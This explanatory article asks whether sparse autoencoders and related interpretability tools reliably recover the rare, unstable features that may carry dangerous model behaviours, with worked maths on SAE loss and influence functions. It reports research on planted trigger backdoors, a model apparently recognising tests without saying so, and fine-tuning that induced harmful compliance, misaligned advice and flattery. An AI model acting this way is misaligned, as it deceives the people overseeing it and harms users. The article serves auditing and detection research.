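# Are safety-relevant behaviours in language models carried by stable or unstable features?

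## The question and the concepts it depends on

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). An activation can have thousands of entries, and a single entry usually means little to a human reader. Researchers therefore use tools that break an activation into components, hoping that each component represents one recognisable thing, such as a city, a bug in code or flattery.

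If a researcher runs the same tool twice on the same model and changes only the random starting point, some components appear both times and others don't. The question is whether these stable components or the unstable ones carry the behaviours that matter for safety, such as deceiving a user, helping with a weapon, or sabotaging a task when a particular phrase appears. If the unstable components mostly carry them, interpretability would be weakest at the job many people want it for.

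### Features and superposition

A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for something the model represents, and the further an activation reaches along it, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was present both when the model processed text mentioning the bridge and when it processed pictures of it.

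The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, since some concepts seem to need a curved surface or several dimensions at once. They also require that a feature not only correlate with a concept but change what the model does in the matching way when it is strengthened or suppressed.

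Models appear to hold many more features than they have dimensions, which is the superposition hypothesis. The geometry allows it: a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, and if only a few features are active on any one token, they seldom interfere. The cost falls on anyone who tries to read single neurons, because one neuron then responds to several unrelated things. (Neurons can end up mixed for other reasons too, as Barez and colleagues point out, so superposition is still a hypothesis.)

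### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active elements of a large learned list. The list is the SAE's dictionary, and each element is a latent. An encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and gives each latent $i$ a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most latents. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

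$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$. If every direction has length one, the loss that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\;\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\;\Big]$$

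where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over all the tokens in the training text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on every unit of strength, at price $\lambda$, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Another common version, the TopK SAE, drops the charge and simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths.

As a toy example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights are (1, −0.8), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets 0, −1 and −1, and the decoder offset is zero. The input activation is (3, 5).

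- Latent 1 gets 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Latent 2 gets −3 + 5 − 1 = 1.
- Latent 3 gets 1.8 + 4 − 1 = 4.8.

The decoder adds 1 × (0, 1) to 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to get (2.88, 4.84). The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.58, so the loss on this token is 0.62. Latents 1 and 2 could have reconstructed the activation exactly, at strengths 3 and 5, but the penalty would have made the loss 0.8.

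Now suppose we switch off only latent 2. The squared error rises to 1.36, the sparsity penalty falls to 0.48, and the loss on this token rises from 0.62 to 1.84. Latent 2 matters a good deal on this token, but training minimises the average loss over all tokens. If latent 2 fires on one token in a million, losing it raises the average loss by only about 0.0000012, so training gets almost no signal to position it correctly. Much of the worry about rare components comes from this weak signal.

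The loss does not require a latent to mean anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that labels come afterwards. A person or another model looks at the inputs on which a latent is most active and works out what they have in common. A latent may match one feature of the model, a blend of several, or nothing in particular. Many papers also call latents "features", which makes it easy to forget that the match is an open question.

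### Stability, the stable core and the unstable tail

One way to check whether a latent reflects the model, and not an accident of training, is to train again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, turned this into a number for each latent. They trained many SAEs on the same data with the same settings and different random seeds, and picked one as the anchor. For each anchor latent they searched every other dictionary for the direction closest to it. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and they counted anything from 0.7 up as a match. If a match turned up in $X$ of the $N$ other dictionaries, they estimated the latent's stability as

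$$\hat{p} = X/N$$

A latent's stability is the probability that retraining the dictionary from another seed produces a close match to it. The stable core consists of the latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs, and the unstable tail consists of those that reappear in at most 5%. In the main experiment, on the small model GPT-2, about half the latents belonged to the core and about a tenth to the tail.

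Both cut-offs are choices. A cosine of 0.7 is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two "matching" directions, and a stricter rule would shrink the core and enlarge the tail. When a latent does not reappear, the second dictionary may still capture its information by covering the same region of activation space with differently placed directions.

### Four things "tail" can mean

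People who worry about the tail may have any of four rankings in mind.

- Rarity in the data: how seldom the training text mentions a concept, whatever component represents it. There are two bodies of text to consider, the one behind the model and the one behind the SAE. Templeton and colleagues used similar mixtures for both and could not tell which of the two frequencies mattered.
- Firing rate: the share of tokens on which a latent is active.
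- Share of variance or curvature. Variance is about activations: how much of their spread a component accounts for. Curvature is about weights: how fast the model's loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.
- Reproducibility, which is stability as defined above.

These do overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. But the rates differ by a factor of less than three, and it is easy to find components that rank low on one list and high on another.

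A latent that fires rarely can account for more variance than one that fires often. Ignoring overlaps, a latent contributes its firing rate times the square of its strength to the average squared size of the activations. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 at strength 50 therefore contributes 0.25, while one that fires on one token in 10 at strength 1 contributes 0.1, although it fires a thousand times as often.

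How rare a concept is in the data also doesn't determine how often the latents representing it fire, because a concept does not need a latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Latents that fire often could specify a rarely mentioned town in the same way.

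The cleanest case of poor reproducibility without rarity is artificial. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions out of 100 known directions, adding up eight at a time with equal strength. Eighty of the directions were generic and twenty lay in one shared plane. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time, while the twenty reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though they came from the same list and had the same strength. The trouble is geometric. Many different sets of arrows describe a plane about equally well, and each training run settles on its own set. (A rate of 25% is above the 5% cut-off, so strictly these latents sit between the core and the tail. The experiment shows one way that instability can arise, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises like this.)

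### The worry as an argument

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), compared very rare features to dark matter. He suggested that they might be the vast majority of a model's features and that, below some frequency, researchers might never be able to resolve them, though he also thought them less important because they come up so seldom. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, disagreed about the importance, at least for safety. Rare features may represent risks or safety violations, they wrote, and training on average loss often overlooks them. Put as an argument, the worry runs:

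1. Dangerous behaviours are rare.
2. Rare components carry rare behaviours.
3. Interpretability tools recover rare components least reliably.
4. So dangerous behaviours are the ones these tools are likeliest to miss.

The argument is valid only if "rare" means the same thing in every step, and it probably doesn't. In step 1, "rare" refers to how often a model misbehaves. In step 2, it refers to how often a feature fires. The evidence for step 3 concerns a mixture of data frequency, variance and geometry.

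Testing step 1 means counting how often the behaviour occurs in realistic use. A selection effect supports the step, because developers find common dangerous behaviours during testing and train against them, so those that survive to release tend to be rare. But many safety-relevant behaviours are not rare. For example, a chat model that refuses harmful requests does so whenever someone makes one.

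Testing step 2 requires ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. A researcher could find the latents on which a dangerous behaviour depends and look up their firing rates and their stability across seeds. No study seems to have done this directly, so the evidence has to come from cases that each address part of the question. Step 2 could easily be false, because a rare behaviour might come from a common component active at an unusual strength, or from ordinary components that are seldom active together.

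Some evidence suggests that unstable latents have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable latents harmed next-token prediction much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. This is weaker evidence against step 2 than it seems, because a component that determines one reply in a million cannot noticeably change an average, as with latent 2 in the toy case.

Step 3 is the best supported of the three premises. The evidence comes from repeated training, from comparing a dictionary with concepts the model demonstrably represents, and from artificial data for which researchers know the right answer. In Barez and colleagues' summary, frequent, semantically clear latents tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. The plane experiment complicates this because it produced instability without rarity.

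Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to searches that rely on individual latents. Researchers could test it directly by planting dangerous behaviours of different rarity in a set of models and counting how many of the behaviours auditors find with each tool.

### Three things people call safety-relevant

How plausible steps 1 and 2 are depends on what kind of behaviour is at issue.

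Hazardous knowledge, such as how to produce a biological weapon, consists of particular facts that few documents contain. It is therefore reasonable to guess that these facts are rare in the training data, and some of them might have their own narrow components.

A disposition, such as deception, flattery or refusal, is a tendency that a model shows across many topics. There is no obvious reason for the component behind it to be active only rarely. If a model generally flatters users, the component behind that habit should be active in many conversations.

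Conditional behaviours appear only when a trigger is present. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone deliberately trains into the model, using a trigger they choose. An auditor has to find both the component that detects the trigger and the components that produce the behaviour. The first may almost never be active, while a behaviour such as writing insecure code may depend on components the model uses routinely.

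Researchers can mistake a latent that represents a behaviour for evidence that the model is disposed to it. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent that fires on stories about liars is evidence that the model knows about lying. It might be stable without showing whether the model is disposed to deceive anyone.

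### Other tools, and why the tail troubles them too

SAEs are one tool among several in 2026, and the conclusion of the argument would matter less if the others covered the tail.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, using labelled examples of the concept they want to detect. Probes are often better than SAEs at detecting a known concept. In *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat classifiers built on the raw activations, even when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. Peng and colleagues conclude that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody had specified. Because researchers have to name a probe's concept in advance, probes are poorly suited to finding dangerous behaviours nobody has thought of. Probes for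 very rare behaviours are also hard to train, because examples are hard to collect.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million latents were stable across seeds. The layer has a comparable number of neurons, 20,480 after accounting for sign, and in most configurations more than half of the stable latents essentially duplicated single neurons. Widening the transcoder added few stable latents.

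The newest family consists of models trained to describe activations in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short description, the second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to take a situation for a test without mentioning it. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and the descriptions sometimes contain false statements about the text.

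A good reconstruction is limited evidence that a description explains an activation, because Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a consistent result from a similar system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

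These systems are also trained on average reconstruction error, so rare or small components are in the same position as latent 2. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained describers for the open model Qwen3-8B and tracked their scores on several tests. Every score rose over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique was used to reach a maths answer. One explanation they offer is that the describers replaced details that help reconstruction little with details that help it more. They did not test whether this happens to rare components, though one would expect it to.

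Describing every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. For models trained to keep a word secret, the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's reply, and they mentioned it less often when the stretch was longer.

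## How rare data affects an estimate: influence functions and robust statistics

SAEs, transcoders and plain-English describers all learn by minimising an average loss over a large body of text. The influence function, which Frank Hampel set out in 1974, is the standard statistical tool for measuring how far a few unusual data points can move an average or any other estimate. By this measure, one example of a rare concept has a great deal of influence on an estimate of that concept, yet all the examples together barely affect the loss that an SAE minimises.

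### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose an estimate $T$ depends on a distribution $G$ of data. Mix in a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of extra data, all of it at one point $z$, and see how fast the estimate moves. Fisher and Kennedy (2019), in *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*, write this as a derivative:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \varepsilon}\, T\big((1-\varepsilon)\,G + \varepsilon\,\delta_z\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

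Here $\delta_z$ is the distribution with all its mass at $z$. Adding one point at $z$ to a large sample of $n$ points moves the estimate by about $\mathrm{IF}(z)/n$.

If the estimate is the mean $\mu$, the mixture has mean $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon z$, so the influence of $z$ is $z - \mu$. It has no upper limit. The median behaves differently: the influence of a point depends on which side of the median it lies, and not on how far away it is. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the smallest and largest values and averages the rest, falls in between. Its influence function grows with $z$ up to the cut-off and is flat beyond it. (It doesn't drop to zero, because one more extreme value shifts the cut-offs.)

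An estimator's gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of its influence function over all $z$. It is infinite for the mean. For normally distributed data with standard deviation 1, it is about 1.25 for the median and about 1.40 for the mean computed after trimming 20% of the data from each end.

The breakdown point describes larger amounts of bad data. It is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate as far away as they liked. For the mean this share is essentially zero, since one point is enough. For the 20% trimmed mean it is 20%, and for the median it is 50%. Five numbers are enough to see the difference:

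| Data | Mean | 20% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 | 102 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 400, 500 | 181.2 | 135 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 300, 400, 500 | 240.6 | 234 | 300 |

### The average over a rare group

Now let the estimate be the average activation over the tokens that mention some concept, such as a particular nerve agent. Let $A$ be the set of activations from those tokens, $p$ their share of all tokens, and $T$ their average. Mixing in a share $\varepsilon$ of data at a point $x$ inside $A$ changes the average to

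$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p\,T + \varepsilon x}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T_\varepsilon - T = \frac{\varepsilon\,(x-T)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}$$

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting it shrink to zero leaves $(x-T)/p$. If $x$ lies outside $A$, the average over $A$ doesn't change at all. With $\mathbf{1}_A(x)$ equal to 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside, the influence function is therefore

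$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_A(x)\,(x - T)}{p}$$

In a billion tokens, a concept with $p$ = one in a million has 1,000 examples, and one more example moves the estimate by a thousandth of that example's distance from the current estimate. A concept with $p$ = one in a thousand has a million examples, so one more moves the estimate by only a millionth of that distance.

Labelling mistakes therefore affect estimates for rare concepts more. Ten wrongly labelled tokens among 1,000 move the average activation by 1% of the distance between their activations and the average, while ten among a million move it by 0.001%. Random sampling error is also larger for the rare concept, at about 3% of the standard deviation of individual activations, compared with 0.1% for the common one.

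An error of 3% is still small, so at this frequency a shortage of examples probably isn't enough to explain why a latent disappears when researchers retrain a dictionary. Influence functions also estimate the effect of changing the data, while retraining from another seed leaves the data unchanged. A component can be sensitive to a new seed but not to new data, or the reverse.

The formula also assumes that the tokens in $A$ are already labelled. An SAE is trained without labels, so it has to find the group before it can estimate anything about it.

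### Robust methods can discard a real group

A robust method limits how much unusual points can change an estimate. This helps if the points are errors, but hurts if they are the only examples of a real concept. We can't tell which they are from their distance to the rest of the data alone.

*Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* (Maurer, Paudice and colleagues, 2021) extends trimming to methods that learn structure from unlabelled data. It covers clustering, subspace fitting and sparse coding, the last of which is closely related to what an SAE does. The loss on a data point is its squared distance from the nearest point the model can produce, and ordinary training minimises the average loss $\Phi$. A data point with loss $R$ has influence $R - \Phi$ on that average, which again has no upper limit.

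Their alternative is an L-statistic, a weighted average of ranked values. The losses are ranked from smallest to largest, larger losses never get more weight than smaller ones, and losses outside the smallest share $\zeta$ get zero weight. In the simplest version, the model learns only from the best-reconstructed share $\zeta$ of the data. This bounds the influence of any single point.

The main theorem covers data that mix a clean part, which some model fits tightly, with contamination that no model fits well. If the two parts differ in certain ways, the robust method does nearly as well on the clean part as a good reference model. The theorem guarantees nothing outside the clean part, and the user has to choose $\zeta$ from an estimate of the amount of contamination.

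Maurer and colleagues describe a case in which a robust method can ignore half of the data, even though none of it is contaminated. The data form two distant clusters, and the model is a single point. If $\zeta$ is small enough, the best robust solution can be the centre of one cluster.

Much milder trimming could remove every example of a rare concept. Suppose someone trained an SAE on a billion tokens and dropped the 0.1% with the worst reconstructions. Those million tokens could easily include all 1,000 examples of a one-in-a-million concept, because a dictionary with no latent for a concept reconstructs it badly. Dropping them would remove the error that could have led the SAE to learn the concept. If the concept changes the activations only slightly, its tokens might not be dropped, but learning it would then do little to reduce the SAE's loss.

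A real group can be distinguished from errors because its members resemble each other. A thousand mentions of a nerve agent probably share a direction in activation space, unlike a thousand unrelated glitches. Anyone who trims the data could therefore look for shared directions among the discarded tokens. The usual SAE objective does no trimming, and one proposal for helping dictionaries capture rare concepts instead gives badly reconstructed tokens more weight.

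### What a latent is worth to a sparse autoencoder

Even without trimming, an SAE with a limited number of latents gains little from a rare one. Suppose a feature has a direction at right angles to everything else in the activation, and is present at strength $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens. Without a latent for it, the squared error on each of those tokens is higher by $a^2$. The average over all tokens is then higher by

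$$p \cdot \mathbb{E}[a^2]$$

where the expectation covers only the tokens on which the feature is present. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $a = 10$, this comes to $10^{-4}$.

The same slot could instead be used to split a latent for city names into two, say one for capitals and one for other cities. The original latent fires on one token in a thousand and leaves a residual variance (average squared error) of 1 when it fires. Splitting it could remove up to $10^{-3} \times 1 = 10^{-3}$ from the average error over all tokens, ten times as much as representing the rare feature would. A split that removed only a tenth of the latent's error would match the rare feature. The rare feature would need a strength of about 32 to match a split that removed all the error.

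The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ changes these numbers only slightly. The best setting for the rare latent is $a - \lambda/2$, and the net saving is $p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2$, which is 99% of the earlier figure when $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 10$. But a latent gives no net saving for a feature with a strength below $\lambda/2$, so even a very common feature can go missing if it is that weak.

These sums show the direction of the incentive, but they don't predict exactly what a given SAE will learn, because training adjusts all the latents at once and may settle on a suboptimal solution. Still, they explain why a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily use its extra latents for rare concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) finds that as the dictionary gets very wide, the ideal solution keeps refining its categories until every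 separate direction in the data has a latent. In that limit, rare concepts get latents, along with every fine subdivision of the common ones.

Dorrell also shows that in an optimal dictionary no latent fires only when another is active. This could be a problem for narrow concepts. If every mention of a nerve agent also involves chemistry, an optimal dictionary can't have both a latent that fires on all chemistry and one that fires only on nerve agents. The chemistry latent may stop firing on nerve-agent tokens, which researchers call absorption, or nerve agents may get no latent of their own.

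### Equally useful features can take up unequal variance

Rewarding latents by $p \cdot \mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is more of a problem because models often don't represent important features strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy one was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. Each fact had its own output, so both were equally useful. The networks got both right on every held-out test example.

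*Representation biases*, the follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard one explained about 5%. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, they saw two clusters that matched the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. But the network was using the hard feature. Shifting the activations along its direction flipped the network's answers to the hard question without changing its answers to the easy one. This took a smaller shift than flipping the easy answers did.

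The order of learning explains part of the gap, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways that aren't equivalent. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions and makes activity less similar between networks trained on the same task. This instability is in the model itself and is separate from the instability of a dictionary trained on one fixed model.

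In another experiment, features present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks again learned all of them perfectly. Some of this gap is expected because, if a yes-or-no feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount, the variance it produces is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. A feature present in 10% of the data is also far more common than the features that worry safety researchers.

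The bias towards easy features isn't universal. One type of image network favoured shape over colour, even though colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings removed or slightly reversed the gap in the small networks. No one trained an SAE on these activations either. But if two features are equally frequent and one has ten times the variance, a latent for that feature reduces an SAE's reconstruction error ten times as much, and here the difference in variance was unrelated to how much the model relied on each feature.

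### The neural-network version, and what damping does

Koh and Liang adapted influence functions to neural networks in 2017. The question becomes how the trained weights, and then the model's behaviour, would change if one training example counted slightly more. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give the derivation. Let the weights $\theta$ minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ examples, and add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to example $z$, whose loss is $L(z,\theta)$. At the new minimum the total gradient must be zero:

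$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, gives

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. If the weights don't interact, it holds one curvature per weight, and its inverse divides the push on each weight by that curvature. The same push therefore moves a weight further if the loss is flat in its direction. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$. To estimate the effect on some behaviour $m$, such as the probability of a particular answer, one multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of $m$:

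$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The average over a rare group is a special case. If $\theta$ is an estimate of $T$, with loss $\tfrac12 (x-\theta)^2$ on tokens in $A$ and zero on all others, then the curvature is 1 on a share $p$ of the tokens and 0 on the rest, so it averages $p$. The factor $1/p$ in the earlier formula is therefore an inverse curvature. Weights that matter only on rare inputs also tend to have low curvature, because the Hessian is an average over all the training data.

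In real networks some curvatures are close to zero or negative, and the inverse of $H$ becomes very large or doesn't exist. A common remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\gamma$ to every curvature, replacing $H$ with $H + \gamma I$. *RelatIF* (2020) notes that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and cites Koh and Liang's finding that damped estimates remain meaningful in practice.

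Damping reduces the multiplier far more for weights with low curvature. With damping of $10^{-2}$, the multiplier for a weight with curvature 1 falls from 1 to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. For a weight with curvature $10^{-4}$, it falls from 10,000 to 1/0.0101, or about 99, a cut of about 100-fold.

The same damping would nearly erase the difference in influence between the two earlier concepts. For the concept with $p = 10^{-6}$, the multiplier drops from 1,000,000 to 100. For the one with $p = 10^{-3}$, it drops from 1,000 to 91. An example of the rarer concept has a thousand times as much influence on that concept's estimate as an example of the more common concept has on its own, but the damped calculation makes it look only about 10% more influential.

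This seems to matter in practice. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that the low-curvature components are essential for good influence estimates. Many methods compute the inverse step by step, and stopping early acts as implicit damping, which weakens those components most. Instead of damping, Hong and colleagues used a cut-off in their tests that ignored every direction with a curvature of $10^{-4}$ or less, which sets any influence through those directions to zero. They did not test how much this choice affected their results.

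For language models the full Hessian is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. One popular approximation, K-FAC, assumes that the inputs to a layer are statistically independent of the gradients that come back to it. As Hong and colleagues point out, K-FAC therefore can't represent the fact that parameters which are rarely active also rarely receive large gradients. In their experiments on small networks that read handwritten digits, more accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores. (Curvature also plays a part in research on memorised text, where researchers use it to edit weights.)

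### Tracing behaviours back to training data

For some years it was unclear whether these estimates meant much for deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that the estimates could differ from the result of retraining without the example, and that they were sensitive to the network's depth and regularisation. In 2022 Bae and colleagues attributed the difference to several causes, including damping and training that stops before reaching a minimum. They concluded that practical estimates measure roughly how the model would change if one adjusted it for the missing example while keeping its weights and predictions close to what they were, rather than how it would change if retrained.

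Later work attributed some of the apparent error in influence estimates to the retraining used to test them. As Hong and colleagues summarise it, retraining is so random that much of this apparent error comes from the random starting point and the training process. Doubts remain for language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that influence estimates correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers change the data.

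Tests from 2026 are more direct. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, one with and one without every training sentence they could find that had a given property. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. For one grammatical pattern ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. For facts such as which city is a country's capital, the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

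Facts are usually rarer than grammatical patterns, but they differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Sindlinger and colleagues also left out facts whose two halves appeared together fewer than ten times, because a model could hardly have learned them. Even for the facts they kept, accuracy started at about 20%, and removing the supporting sentences lowered it by only three or four percentage points.

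Results also depend heavily on how researchers measure the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, planted a backdoor in the open model Qwen3-8B that made it answer science questions wrongly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They tried to find the poisoned training examples with four gradient-based methods. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.1, the best method scored 0.872 when they measured the model's preference for the wrong answer, but 0.481 when they measured the average loss over the whole response. The other three methods scored between 0.09 and 0.22.

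In a related experiment, Li and colleagues suggest that averaging the loss over a long response dilutes the signal from the answer. Removing the 10% of the data that the best method ranked highest cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. So attribution can work well for a behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, as long as the researchers know what the behaviour is. But judging by the random score, roughly a tenth of the training examples were poisoned, so the behaviour was rare only in that it needed a trigger.

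Attribution can also reveal whether a behaviour depends on a few examples or on many. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on harmful career advice until 45% of its answers to a broader set of questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples and retraining lowered the rate only to 40%, so no small set of examples was responsible for the whole effect. Removing the least influential 20% instead raised the rate to almost 55%, so the influence scores were still informative.

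A behaviour that nobody planted also depended on a sizeable share of the data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an open model that began to comply with harmful requests during preference training (which teaches a model to favour one of two answers), but only when the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire used a probe to rank the 378,000 training pairs, and removing the top 30,000 reduced the behaviour by 63%. Removing the same number ranked by a gradient-based method reduced it less, and that method cost ten times as much to run. *Concept Influence* likewise reports that simple probe-based methods performed comparably to classical influence functions and ran more than ten times faster.

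In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an open model on 25,000 documents, after which it tended to tell distressed users that their feelings were valid. Only about 50 of the documents (0.2%) contained such wording. Yet retraining without the 10% of documents that each attribution method ranked highest did not make the model say this less often.

The methods might have missed the right documents. On a mixture of half harmful and half harmless data, filtering with one of them, an improved version of K-FAC, lowered the rate of misaligned answers barely more than random removal did. Paulo and colleagues found that the same approximation filtered a similar mixture well, so the implementation may matter a lot. But Rosser and Lee could test another behaviour, the use of bold text, without attribution. They deleted every bold marker from the training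 data, and the retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers.

Their best guess is that the model had already learned most of these habits in earlier training, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style data brings the persona out. When they trained only on coding problems, every habit they tested except refusal appeared to some degree, and refusal was also the only one that filtering clearly reduced. If they are right, a phrase can be very rare in the fine-tuning data and still come from something the model uses all the time.

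## Which dictionary latents reappear when training is repeated

In published results, the share of latents that reappear under a new random seed ranges from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the model, the kind of SAE and the rule for counting a match. Knowing what the other latents are and why they don't reappear makes it easier to judge whether dangerous behaviours could depend on them.

### Counting matches

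Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the comparison that much later work builds on. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. To pair them up, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents A and B in one dictionary have these cosines with latents C and D in the other:

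| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

C is the nearest match for both A and B, but one-to-one pairing can use it only once. The algorithm pairs A with D and B with C because that gives a higher total than pairing A with C and B with D (1.65 versus 1.00). The choice of rule makes little difference in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a match, and switching to one-to-one pairing gave them nearly the same set of matched latents.

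Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. Across nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

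One unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of longer words, often in other languages. So a narrow latent with a clear meaning can appear in one training run and not in another.

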